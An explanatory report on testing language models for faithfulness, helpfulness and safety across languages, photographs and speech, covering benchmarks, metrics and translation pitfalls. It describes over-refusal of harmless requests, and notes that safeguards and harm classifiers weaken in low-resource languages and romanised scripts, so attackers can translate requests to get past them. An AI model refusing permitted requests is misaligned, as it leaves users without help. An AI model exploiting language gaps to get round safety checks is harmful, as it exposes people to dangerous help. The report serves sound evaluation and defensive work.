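# Testing whether language models are faithful, helpful and safe across languages and input types

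## The three properties and the parts of a test

A language model is a program that learns from large collections of text to predict how text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models with extra training in following requests. People write to these assistants in hundreds of languages, send them photographs of documents and talk to them. But researchers and developers still test them mostly with typed English, and English results can be a poor guide to what other users get. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test in four languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 out of 1 on the English prompts and 0.53 across all four languages, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both.

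The three properties are faithfulness (whether the answer sticks to the material the user supplied), helpfulness (whether it does what the user asked) and safety (whether the model avoids giving harmful help). They are harder to measure in Swahili, or when the input is a photograph, than in typed English, because a low score may come from a bad translation of the question, a blurred photograph or a marker who reads Swahili badly, rather than from the model.

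### From next-word prediction to a chat model

A model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers make chat models, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

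An instruction-tuned model is a language model that developers have trained further, in stages, to follow instructions. They first train it on pairs of an instruction and a good response, so that it answers questions and writes summaries when asked, as *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes. They then train it on comparisons between better and worse answers. For *Instella* (2025), a small open model, the first stage used 2.3 million pairs, and the second aimed to make the output helpful, accurate and safe.

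Both stages teach the model by example. If most of the examples of a good refusal are in English, only a test can show whether the model will refuse the same request in Swahili.

### One leaflet, three properties

Suppose a user wants to know how many tablets an adult may take in a day, and the leaflet in the packet sets a limit of three. She can paste the leaflet's text and ask in English, paste a Swahili version and ask in Swahili, or ask about a photograph of the page.

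The answer is faithful if the leaflet supports everything in it. "Four" contradicts the leaflet, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) calls an intrinsic hallucination. If the leaflet doesn't mention food, "Three, with food" makes an unsupported addition, which the paper calls an extrinsic hallucination. The paper also notes that such additions can be true. Taking the tablets with food may be good advice, but it still counts against faithfulness because it isn't in the document the user asked about.

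Truth about the world is a separate matter. If the printer made a mistake and the limit should be two, the faithful answer is still three. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, draw the same line: a summary of a passage on climate change is unfaithful if it brings in a claim from outside the passage, whereas a model that puts the Eiffel Tower in London is wrong whatever the user supplied. (Researchers also speak of the "faithfulness" of a model's stated reasoning, meaning whether it matches how the model reached its answer, which is a different subject.)

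The boundary between faithfulness and helpfulness is less settled. Alansari and Luqman follow a classification that treats a failure to obey the instruction, such as writing a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence, as a failure of faithfulness. It seems cleaner to put this under helpfulness, since a source can fully support a summary that is far too long. An answer is helpful if it does what a legitimate request asks, in the language the user expects. If someone asks a question in Swahili, answering "Three tablets" in English or copying back the whole leaflet is faithful but may be useless to her.

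Safety is hardly an issue with this question, but it becomes one when another user sends the same leaflet and asks for help poisoning a relative. A safe model does not help with the plan or endorse it. A model that also turns away the first user because her question contains the word "overdose" is declining a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

### Two ways to look safe

A model that refuses every prompt gives no harmful answers and makes no unsupported statements. It would get a perfect score on tests that count only those failures, even though it would be useless. A safety test therefore needs harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and a faithfulness test needs to record how often the model answers.

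Incomprehension is harder to spot, because a model that does not understand a harmful prompt in Swahili will reply with something off topic, which does no harm. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on harmful prompts in ten pairings of a country and a language, and sorted the answers into five labels to try to separate incomprehension from refusal. Three labels are grades of unsafe answer, the mildest being partial or indirect guidance. The fourth is a refusal that recognises the intent, and the fifth is an irrelevant or incoherent reply. Among the 27 models classed as local, the unsafe rate and the rate of irrelevant replies had a correlation of −0.81, so the models that looked safest tended to give more irrelevant replies.

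Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because the percentages of unsafe answers, refusals and irrelevant replies add up to 100. But if the safe-looking models had mostly given refusals in place of unsafe answers, the correlation with irrelevant replies would have been weak.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that accept images, which had lower unsafe rates in several low-resource languages without refusing more often. The paper calls this "robustness-by-failure". Such a model may become less safe as its grasp of the language improves, even if its refusal training doesn't change.

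One way to avoid this problem is to compare the probabilities that a model assigns to prewritten answers, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) does. The test can then detect a preference even if the model's grammar is poor. However, the tester doesn't see what the model would have written to a user.

### The parts of a test

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reduces an evaluation to a choice of items, a score for each item and a rule for combining the scores. For a model $m$ and a pool of questions $Q$,

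$$\text{result}(m, Q) = \text{AGGREGATE}_{\,q \in \text{SELECT}(Q)}\ \text{SCORE}(m, q).$$

The formula is compact and hides several decisions inside SCORE, so it helps to follow the leaflet test through.

A test starts with the prompts. The tester collects, say, 200 leaflets, writes a question with a known answer about each, and makes a Swahili version and a photographed version of every item. These are parallel prompts, meaning that each has exactly one counterpart in every other language or input type tested. Because the versions match, a gap in scores can't be due to the Swahili questions covering harder leaflets. The tester can also read the items that the model got right in English but wrong in Swahili. However, a translated prompt may be one that no Swahili speaker would write. Natively written prompts, which are composed in the language from the start, avoid this problem but have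 no English counterpart.

The model settings are also part of the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to record the model version, the company serving it, the sampling settings that control how random its word choice is, how much reasoning it may do, and whether its safeguards are on. This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Answers vary even at the least random setting, partly because of how providers batch requests, so the guide recommends several attempts at each item. In a multilingual test, the language of any standing instructions around the user's request is another setting, and it is easy to forget.

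The tester keeps the full answers as well as the scores. The tester should keep Swahili answers in the original Swahili, since a translation may correct errors or introduce new ones.

A human rater or a model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) then labels each answer, and a summary rule turns the labels into one number. The choice of rule can change that number a lot. Suppose the tester gives the model each harmful prompt three times, and exactly one of the three answers to each prompt is harmful. The average unsafe rate is 33 per cent, but the rate is 100 per cent if a prompt counts as failed when any of its answers is harmful.

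The last part of a test is the comparison between languages, input types or models. According to a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the scoring criteria should always be the same, but the prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find the best a model can do. In the leaflet example, a tester who wants to know what Swahili speakers get should use ordinary Swahili questions, while one who wants to know what the model is capable of in Swahili may try several phrasings first. The results of these two tests can differ a lot. The guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, so its advice applies to safety tests only by analogy.

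All of this requires an aim. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, issued *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* with draft guidance. It starts with setting objectives and choosing a test, then covers running the test, and ends with analysis and reporting.

### The basic rates

| Rate | Prompts it applies to | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe response rate | harmful | harmful answers ÷ prompts |
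| Refusal rate | harmful | refusals ÷ prompts |
| Over-refusal rate | harmless | refusals ÷ prompts |
| Invalid answer rate | any | answers that are gibberish, off topic or show no understanding ÷ prompts |
| Helpful answer rate | harmless | answers that do what the request asks ÷ prompts |
| Hallucination rate | those with source material | answers with an unsupported statement ÷ answers |

Papers usually call the unsafe response rate the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, but they do not all calculate it the same way. The differences are largest where the model is weak. The following example uses invented results for 100 harmful prompts in each of two languages.

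| | Harmful answers | Refusals | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Swahili | 15 | 35 | 50 |

By the definition in the first table, the model is slightly safer in Swahili, with an unsafe rate of 15 per cent against 20 per cent in English. *Minionese* (2026) instead counts an answer as unsafe whenever the judge does not label it a refusal. If the judge does not mistake gibberish for refusal, that rule gives 25 per cent for English and 65 per cent for Swahili on the same answers, so the model appears safer in English.

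A third calculation keeps the two things apart. Shen and colleagues, according to *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), report the share of answers that are relevant and, separately, the harmful share among those. The unsafe rate is the product of the two:

$$\text{unsafe rate} = \text{relevant share} \times \text{harmful share of relevant answers}.$$

For English this is 0.95 × 0.21 ≈ 0.20, and for Swahili 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. The model is more dangerous in Swahili when it understands the prompt, but it understands Swahili prompts less often. Readers can work out any of these figures from a table with all three columns, but not from a single percentage.

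Hallucination rates similarly depend on the unit counted. Thoresen and Smart used a trained classifier to mark unsupported tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and reported both the share of tokens marked and the share of answers with at least one marked token. For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the token rate rises from 17 per cent in Danish to 36 per cent in Icelandic, while the answer rate rises from 52 to 60 per cent. The gap between the two languages therefore looks much larger by token rate than by answer rate. Thoresen and Smart also warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in languages with less training data, and that models split words in these languages into more tokens, which can inflate the token rate.

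### Resource levels

Most comparisons between languages group them by resource level, meaning how much digital text and labelled data exist for each. The usual reference is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes based on their unlabelled text, measured by Wikipedia pages, and their labelled datasets, counted in two large catalogues.

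| Class | Their name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Swahili, Zulu | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

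Class 3 languages have plenty of text but too little labelled data. Class 4 languages have about as much text as the class 5 "winners" but fewer labelled datasets. Class 0 languages have almost no text or labelled data.

*BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classes predate large language models and proposes four tiers based on the number of words in a cleaned collection of web text: up to 5 million, up to 2 billion, up to 100 billion, and above. Its counts also show that the number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much web text it has. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki has millions of speakers and very little web text. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) also prefers the volume of web text to Wikipedia, which is a questionable measure.

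Researchers also disagree on which languages count as "low-resource". *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the label to classes 0 to 3, and *MLAIRE* (2026) to classes 0 to 2, so Indonesian, in class 3, is low-resource in the first paper and mid-resource in the second. Several papers call Basque low-resource even though it is in class 4. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, calls the definition "somewhat arbitrary". A finding about "low-resource languages" therefore means little without a list of the languages it covers. The classes also measure how much data exists for a language, not how well any particular model handles it.

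### Where a measured gap can come from

Say the model answers 90 per cent of the leaflet questions correctly in English, 70 per cent in Swahili and 60 per cent from photographs of the English leaflets. Four things could produce gaps like these.

A lower score may come from a weakness in the model, which may have been trained on less Swahili or learned to read photographs less well. Users will then meet the same weakness outside the test.

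A poor score may come from the prompt rather than the model. Digital Trends, citing a report by Rest of World, gives a Tigrinya example in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". If a test included that sentence as a harmless medical question, a model may well refuse it. The test would then record over-refusal in Tigrinya, even though the model responded reasonably to the prompt it received. A Tigrinya speaker who read the prompts beforehand would catch this translation artefact.

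A test that uses photographs or speech can fail because the input was converted badly. The tester's camera may blur the small print, or a synthetic voice may mispronounce the name of the drug. Typing out what the photograph shows and asking again helps to find the problem. If the typed version also fails, the photograph was not the main cause. Conversion inside the product, such as a speech recogniser that runs before the model, is different because its errors also affect real users.

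Finally, the judge may score one language less accurately than another. *Minionese* translates answers back into English before scoring them because its judge is less reliable in other languages, but this second translation can add errors. Judge errors can also hide a gap between languages. If the true unsafe rates are 20 per cent in English and 30 per cent in Swahili, and the judge catches 95 per cent of the harmful English answers but only 60 per cent of the harmful Swahili ones, the measured rates will be 19 and 18 per cent.

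## Which languages and input types existing tests cover

Before collecting 200 leaflets, a tester would look for an existing test in the languages and input types she needs. She would find many tests for typed English but very few for photographs of Urdu text, and much of the material in those few would be translated from English.

### How much of the work is in English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 300 papers on language model safety published between 2020 and 2024. It excludes 28 per cent as off topic. The paper's chart of the rest adds up to 169 English-only papers out of 218, or about 78 per cent. Of the English-only papers, 50.6 per cent never name the language they study, so readers may mistake a result about English for one about language models in general.

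This count covers all safety research, so it measures researchers' attention rather than the number of tests. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets for testing and improving safety, found that most of those datasets are also in English. It also found that most of the test datasets look little like real use of these models.

There is far more material outside safety. For *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to filter the abstracts of 370,000 papers from 2021 to 2024, then checked the remaining papers by hand. They found 2,024 papers that present a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test items. They excluded English-only benchmarks, but English is still the most common language, appearing close to 1,000 times, presumably because multilingual benchmarks tend to include it. Chinese, Spanish, French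 and German are also among the most common.

Most of these benchmarks would not help with the leaflet test. In 66.5 per cent of the papers, the system only has to choose among labels, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Another 23.5 per cent test writing, and 10 per cent test both, so only about a third cover the kind of output that a chat user receives. News makes up 17 per cent of the content and social media 13.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for health and 3.8 per cent for law. Five countries (China, India, Germany, the UK and the US) account for at least 40 per cent of the benchmarks.

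Wu and colleagues also found that benchmark builders used untranslated text in 61.4 per cent of cases, human translators in 13.2 per cent, Google Translate in 8.8 per cent and GPT models in 5 per cent. The untranslated share is probably high because of the tasks. A benchmark for sorting news articles can use existing Hindi articles, whereas a safety test needs somebody to write harmful requests in Hindi. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and classed only eight of the 37 as fully native. Most of the others mix native, translated and machine-generated text.

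### Safety tests with text

*All Languages Matter* (2023) introduced XSafety as the first multilingual safety benchmark. XSafety covers 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages, with 2,800 prompts per language and 28,000 in total. If the prompts are spread evenly, there are 200 for each kind of problem in each language.

MultiJail is smaller but reaches further down the resource scale. Its makers translated 315 English prompts into nine other languages, which gives 2,835 translated prompts. The size matters when a tester reads the results. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10 per cent of 315 prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

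$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{315}} \approx 0.033,$$

or 3.3 percentage points either way, before anyone splits the prompts by type of harm.

LinguaSafe, whose languages include Arabic, Thai, Bengali and Malay, tests for over-refusal as well as unsafe answers. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of 27 safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, and one of those five covers only English.

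Only seven of the 27 benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the review's ten other benchmarks, which test general ability. But Mustafa and Wu chose those ten as methodological reference points, so the selection may partly explain the difference.

The review also distinguishes a shortage of data from a shortage of tests. Bengali, with about 230 million native speakers, is usually considered low-resource, but the review lists two benchmarks dedicated to it, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, remain largely absent. Testers therefore can't tell from a language's resource level whether a usable test exists. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier reviews for putting African languages into a generic "low-resource" group.

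A single-language test can partly fill a gap in coverage with fairly few resources. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) was designed around prompts first written in Albanian. Its 2,951 prompts span 11 categories and are short, like something a person might type into a chat window. All of them use the standard written language, so the test does not systematically cover slang or the Gheg and Tosk dialects. The English versions come from Google Translate without systematic correction, so they serve as a reading aid rather than as parallel prompts. The suggested scoring sorts answers only into safe and unsafe, with no category for invalid answers.

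Safety benchmarks often leave out dialect. Mustafa and Wu gave 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks a zero for covering dialect and code-switching (mixing languages within a conversation or a sentence). In a check on 12 benchmarks, the two agreed poorly on this score (0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they tightened the definition afterwards. The count of 18 is therefore uncertain, but Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, also conclude that most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text. Two of the three work for a company called Tuteliq.

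### Adding images and speech

Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 34 use text only. The exceptions are Lingua-SafetyBench, with images; MuTox, with speech in 30 languages; and BharatBench, which tests general ability in Indian languages with text, images and speech. MuTox tests recognition of toxic speech, but not how an assistant responds to a harmful spoken request.

The review's count omits at least one image test. MM-SafetyBench contains 5,040 pairs of text and images, originally in English. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* adapts it to 12 languages, for a total of 60,480 pairs. The researchers translated the text and overlaid it on generated pictures. They also checked the Arabic and Urdu images by eye, since software can break the letters, cut them off or run them in the wrong direction.

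*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 100,440 image-text pairs in Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish. The paper counts some of these languages as "non-high-resource", but the test covers no language from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The harmful content is mainly in the image in about half of the pairs and mainly in the text in the rest.

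| Test | Input | Languages | Items | Items per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | text | 10 | 28,000 | 2,800 |
| MultiJail | text | 9, besides English | 2,835 | 315 |
| AlbanianLLMSafety | text | 1 | 2,951 | 2,951 |
| 12-language MM-SafetyBench | text and images | 12 | 60,480 | 5,040 |
| Lingua-SafetyBench | text and images | 10 | 100,440 | 10,044 |

The item totals overstate how varied the image tests are. Lingua-SafetyBench has 4,944 picture-led items per language, in three formats: a picture, an image of written words, and the two stacked together. Each format has the same number of items, which suggests that every case appears once in each format. If so, there are about 1,650 distinct cases per language.

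Some tests also reuse items from others. MM-SafetyBench supplied 43 per cent of the picture-led items in Lingua-SafetyBench, and XSafety supplied 26 per cent of the text-led ones. Poor results on both Lingua-SafetyBench and the 12-language MM-SafetyBench are therefore weaker evidence that a model is unsafe than poor results on two independent tests.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, also includes text with images. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), AILuminate covers 12 areas of harm in Chinese, English and French, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese.

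The grid below sorts these tests by property, language and input type. It counts tests of general ability as tests of helpfulness, although a model can pass an exam in Hausa and still be poor at doing what a Hausa speaker asks. "None of 37" refers to Mustafa and Wu's review.

| Input and languages | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | General ability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, high-resource | XSafety, AILuminate | LinguaSafe | hundreds of benchmarks | Thoresen and Smart |
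| Text, low-resource | MultiJail, AlbanianLLMSafety | LinguaSafe, BanglaGuard | AfroBench (64 African languages) | outside the review |
| Images, high-resource | Lingua-SafetyBench, AILuminate | none of 37 | outside the review | outside the review |
| Images, low-resource | 12-language MM-SafetyBench, for some languages | none of 37 | BharatBench | outside the review |
| Speech | MuTox, for toxic speech only | none of 37 | BharatBench | outside the review |

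The over-refusal column has the clearest gap. None of the five benchmarks that measure over-refusal systematically uses images or speech. Spoken harmful requests are another gap, at least among these 37 benchmarks.

The faithfulness column is harder to interpret. Mustafa and Wu were looking for safety benchmarks, and Wu and colleagues excluded datasets with images or sound from their set of 2,024. Testers would therefore need a separate search to find out whether anyone has checked faithfulness to, for example, a recording in Swahili.

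### What developers report

Developers also run their own tests and publish some of the results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 such documents and found that five mentioned any multilingual safety work. Their count dates from 2025, so it does not cover the current GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

Anyone checking a newer card should look for the name of each language tested and a separate rate for it, since a single average labelled "multilingual evaluation" is not much use. Mustafa and Wu give an example from RabakBench, a test built for Singapore, where WildGuard, a model that flags harmful text, scored 78.89 out of 100 on Singlish and 2.32 on Tamil. The average, about 41, is far from both scores. For images and speech, the card should also give the language of the words in the picture or recording, since a photograph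 with an English caption does not test Tamil.

A model's list of supported languages is weak evidence that it has been tested in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues note that two guard models (models that screen prompts or answers for harm) are listed as covering 17 and 119 languages, and that their multilingual data relies heavily on machine translations of English safety data. According to Mustafa and Wu, DuoGuard's developers claim it supports 29 languages but evaluated it in four, all high-resource.

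### Tests of dangerous knowledge

Some safety tests measure whether a model could help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or with serious cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, says in its July 2026 brief that these tests are especially concentrated in English. Developers increasingly keep them private, so outsiders can't check the coverage.

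A developer who tests only in English could miss safeguards that work in English but fail in another language. They could also underestimate what the model knows, because some of the relevant technical literature is in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nobody has established whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters around it, or both. It therefore recommends testing the bare model and the finished product separately.

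These tests also need to measure "uplift", as specified in the brief, rather than the unsafe response rate. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with their other resources, so it depends on the language. An answer may add little for someone who can search the web in English, but a lot for someone who can search only in a language with few technical pages. The brief therefore calls for search baselines in each target language.

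Staffing is a serious obstacle because few people have both the native fluency and the subject expertise needed to write and grade test items. The usual shortcut is to send English prompts to a translation service, but the prompts may contain sensitive details, and export rules may restrict who can handle them. The brief makes recommendations but reports neither test results nor which languages any member company covers.

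### Choosing the languages

A tester who can afford six languages besides English has several defensible ways to pick them, and each gives a different six.

Developers can choose which languages to test by how many users each has, estimated from the product's own logs or from numbers of speakers. This focuses testing on the languages in which most conversations happen. But logs undercount people who tried the assistant in their own language, got poor answers and switched to English or gave up, and speaker numbers include many people who will never use the product.

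Testers can also choose languages by risk, which gives a different list. The Frontier Model Forum suggests considering threat activity in a region and where attackers are likely to find weak safeguards. It recommends testing deliberate attacks in a wider range of languages than ordinary use, since an attacker can translate a request into a language that almost no customers speak. Tests in languages chosen this way do little to measure whether ordinary users get helpful or faithful answers.

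Which languages a test covers often depends on whether native speakers are available. Without them, a tester can't tell whether the model or the prompt caused a strange answer, so there is a good case for dropping a language that nobody on the team can read. But the languages with the fewest researchers and annotators then drop out first, and these often have no existing test. A tester who leaves out Tigrinya for this reason should say so in the results, so that readers don't assume the model performs well in it.

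Script matters most when the input is an image. Photographs of French, Finnish and Swahili text can't show whether a model can read right-to-left text, because all three languages are written left to right. For speech, accent and dialect matter instead of script. People also write some languages in more than one script. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems that flag harmful text, and even the more capable ones stayed near chance in some cases, including romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters).

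Choosing languages by official status gives testers a ready-made list that is easy to defend. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* tested five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union, which suits a paper about EU policy. The list includes Irish and Maltese but leaves out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak. A developer's list of supported languages is just as convenient, but its drawback is that the developer chose the languages.

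No single criterion is enough, so the Frontier Model Forum proposes tiers: full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum safety check for low-resource languages. The same approach works for input types. Ten languages, three input types and three properties make 90 combinations, which is more than most teams can test properly. A tester could run the text prompts in all ten languages and add photographs and speech in three or four, including a low-resource language and, for the photographs, a language with a non-Latin script.

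## Preparing test prompts in each language

A tester who has chosen her languages still has only English questions about her 200 leaflets. She can run them through translation software, hire a translator, have someone rewrite them for another country, or ask a Swahili speaker to write new ones. The choice can change scores a lot. In *MultiLoKo*, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) found that using translated rather than native questions changed some models' scores in a single language by more than 20 points. By comparison, the three best models' average scores were within half a point of each other.

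### Four ways to get a prompt

Suppose an American medicine leaflet gives the number of a poison line, and the test question is "Who should I call if I take too many?" Translation, by software or a person, changes the words to Swahili but keeps the American number. Cultural adaptation replaces it with the number of a hospital in Dar es Salaam in the leaflet and the answer key. For a natively written prompt, a Tanzanian writer takes a leaflet from a local pharmacy and writes a question that people there would ask.

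| Method | Cost | What stays comparable | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | a few dollars per thousand short prompts | each item has an English counterpart | errors are worse in some languages; settings stay foreign |
| Human translation | a translator and a reviewer for each language | each item has an English counterpart | fewer errors, but settings stay foreign and phrasing may be stiff |
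| Cultural adaptation | a translator who knows both countries, and a new answer key | the purpose of each item | new details can make an item easier or harder |
| Native writing | writers, reviewers and people to try the questions | the type of task | topics and difficulty differ between languages |

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test sets into 11 languages, mostly with GPT-5-mini, which cost $4.20 per 1,000 prompts in a small Thai sample. At that rate, translating the 200 leaflet questions into six languages would cost about $5. The leaflets are longer, so they would cost more.

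The other methods mainly take people's time. For *MultiLoKo*, annotators looked at paragraphs from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and threw out topics that are famous worldwide. A native speaker then wrote a question with one short answer, a reviewer from a different company checked it, and two more people tried to answer it. If either of these two disputed the answer or found the wording ambiguous, Hupkes and Bogoychev dropped the question. They collected 500 questions per language this way.

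Even carefully written native questions aren't equally hard in every language. Tagalog ranked as the second-easiest of the 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions. They could partly check for this because they had also paid for English translations of all the native questions. The Bengali questions ranked 26th for ease when models answered them in Bengali but fourth in English, which suggests that the models' Bengali was a bigger problem than the questions.

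### What translation does to a prompt

Translation can change the meaning of a question. "Can I take these with a drink?" usually refers to alcohol, but a translator may choose a word for any beverage, and the model will reasonably reply that water is fine. In a safety test, the same kind of error can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, making the model seem safer in that language when it was never given the harmful request.

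Translation can also soften a prompt's tone. "Just tell me, will four hurt me?" may become "Would four tablets be inadvisable?" The risk is greater when the translator is a chat model with safety training, which may tone down a harmful prompt or refuse to translate it. In a pilot by Al Sahili and colleagues, GPT-4o produced five unusable translations out of 70 under one set of instructions, and some of them looked like refusals. If a tester drops these items without reporting it, the test becomes milder in that language than in English.

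Translation software sometimes leaves fragments untranslated. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) used DeepL to translate five English tests into 20 languages, and found some answer options left in English or blank. For the three tests with reported figures, they estimate that this affected at most 2.3 per cent of the items in any language, assuming their automatic quality score flagged every case.

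Foreign names and laws in a prompt can cause problems even when the translation is perfect. A question about whether Medicare will pay for a patient's tablets makes little sense in Tanzania. A model that replies with the Tanzanian rules may be helping the user, but its reply will be marked wrong if the answer key was translated from English.

Finally, a translated prompt may be grammatical but sound unlike anything a person would type. It can also be easier to answer than the original. For example, in "The tablet doesn't fit in the box because the ___ is too big," an English reader has to work out which object is too big. In French, *comprimé* (tablet) is masculine and *boîte* (box) is feminine, so the ending of the word for "big" gives away the answer. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues describe how WinoGrande, a test made of such sentences, becomes easier in languages with grammatical gender.

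### Machine translation against human translation

*MultiLoKo* includes human translations and Google Translate versions of the same questions, so it can be used to measure how much translation errors affect scores. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models on both. Every model scored lower on average with machine translation, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. The drop was 2 to 34 per cent of the score with human translation. Hupkes and Bogoychev think the main reason is translation quality, since a bad translation can make a question unanswerable.

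The order of the models barely changed between the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The only changes were three swaps between neighbouring models whose scores were not statistically different to begin with.

The ranking of languages by difficulty changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.88. With machine translation, one model lost 22 points in one language, while others gained about 10 points in some languages. The average score across models was higher with machine translation in Russian, Swedish and Urdu.

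These results make sense if translation errors affect all models alike. A bad Khmer translation would lower every model's Khmer score, making Khmer look harder than it is without changing the models' ranking. A tester could therefore use machine translation to find out which model is best, but not whether a model is worse in Khmer than in Thai.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while many individual answers change. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues compared their DeepL translations with an earlier set, which they say came from ChatGPT. They matched the questions one by one and checked whether each model got both versions right. Overall accuracy was 49.9 per cent with DeepL and 48.9 per cent with the earlier set, but in 22.6 per cent of cases the model got one version right and the other wrong.

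Some of those cases must be luck, since these are multiple-choice tests and weaker models often guess. A tester who reads the questions that a model got right in English but wrong in Swahili shouldn't assume that each one reflects the model's Swahili. She should also record which software made the translations. Wu and colleagues, in their study of 2,000 benchmarks, say that the same earlier set was translated with Google Translate.

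### Translated questions as a substitute for native ones

Even a perfect translation of an American question keeps its American focus. To measure how much this matters, Hupkes and Bogoychev compared scores on questions originally written in each language with scores on English questions that people had translated into it. The difference ranged from −22 to +14 points across languages for GPT-4o, and from −21 to +15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper defines the sign in two opposite ways, so the sizes are more reliable than the directions. The positive and negative differences almost cancel out, so the average for both models is below half a point.

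The models ranked in the same order on native and translated questions. The order of the languages differed, with a rank correlation of 0.78, and it changed more than it did between human and machine translation. A developer who used translated questions to decide which languages need more work could easily pick the wrong ones.

All of this concerns short factual questions with one right answer. Chat users care about much else, so another way to judge a test is to see whether the models that do well on it are also the ones that people prefer. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranks models by those votes. Wu and colleagues took 30 models and compared this ranking with the models' results on several tests. Some of the rank correlations for Chinese were:

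| Test | Source of the Chinese questions | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | human translation | 0.855 |
| ARC (science questions) | machine translation | 0.818 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | native | 0.682 |
| Global MMLU (English-language exams) | human translation | 0.487 |
| MMLU (English-language exams) | machine translation | 0.473 |

Wu and colleagues compare CMMLU with the two versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and conclude that localised tests are crucial. But the comparison covers only one native test in one language, and CMMLU's questions differ from MMLU's, so it isn't clear that translation caused the gap. The translated science and mathematics tests both had higher correlations than the native exam. In these data, a test's subject seems to matter at least as much as where its questions came from.

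Wu and colleagues also take Global MMLU's higher correlation as a sign that good translation matters. But the correlation is only 0.014 higher than for machine-translated MMLU in Chinese, and 0.004 to 0.028 higher in the four other languages. These differences are too small to be strong evidence.

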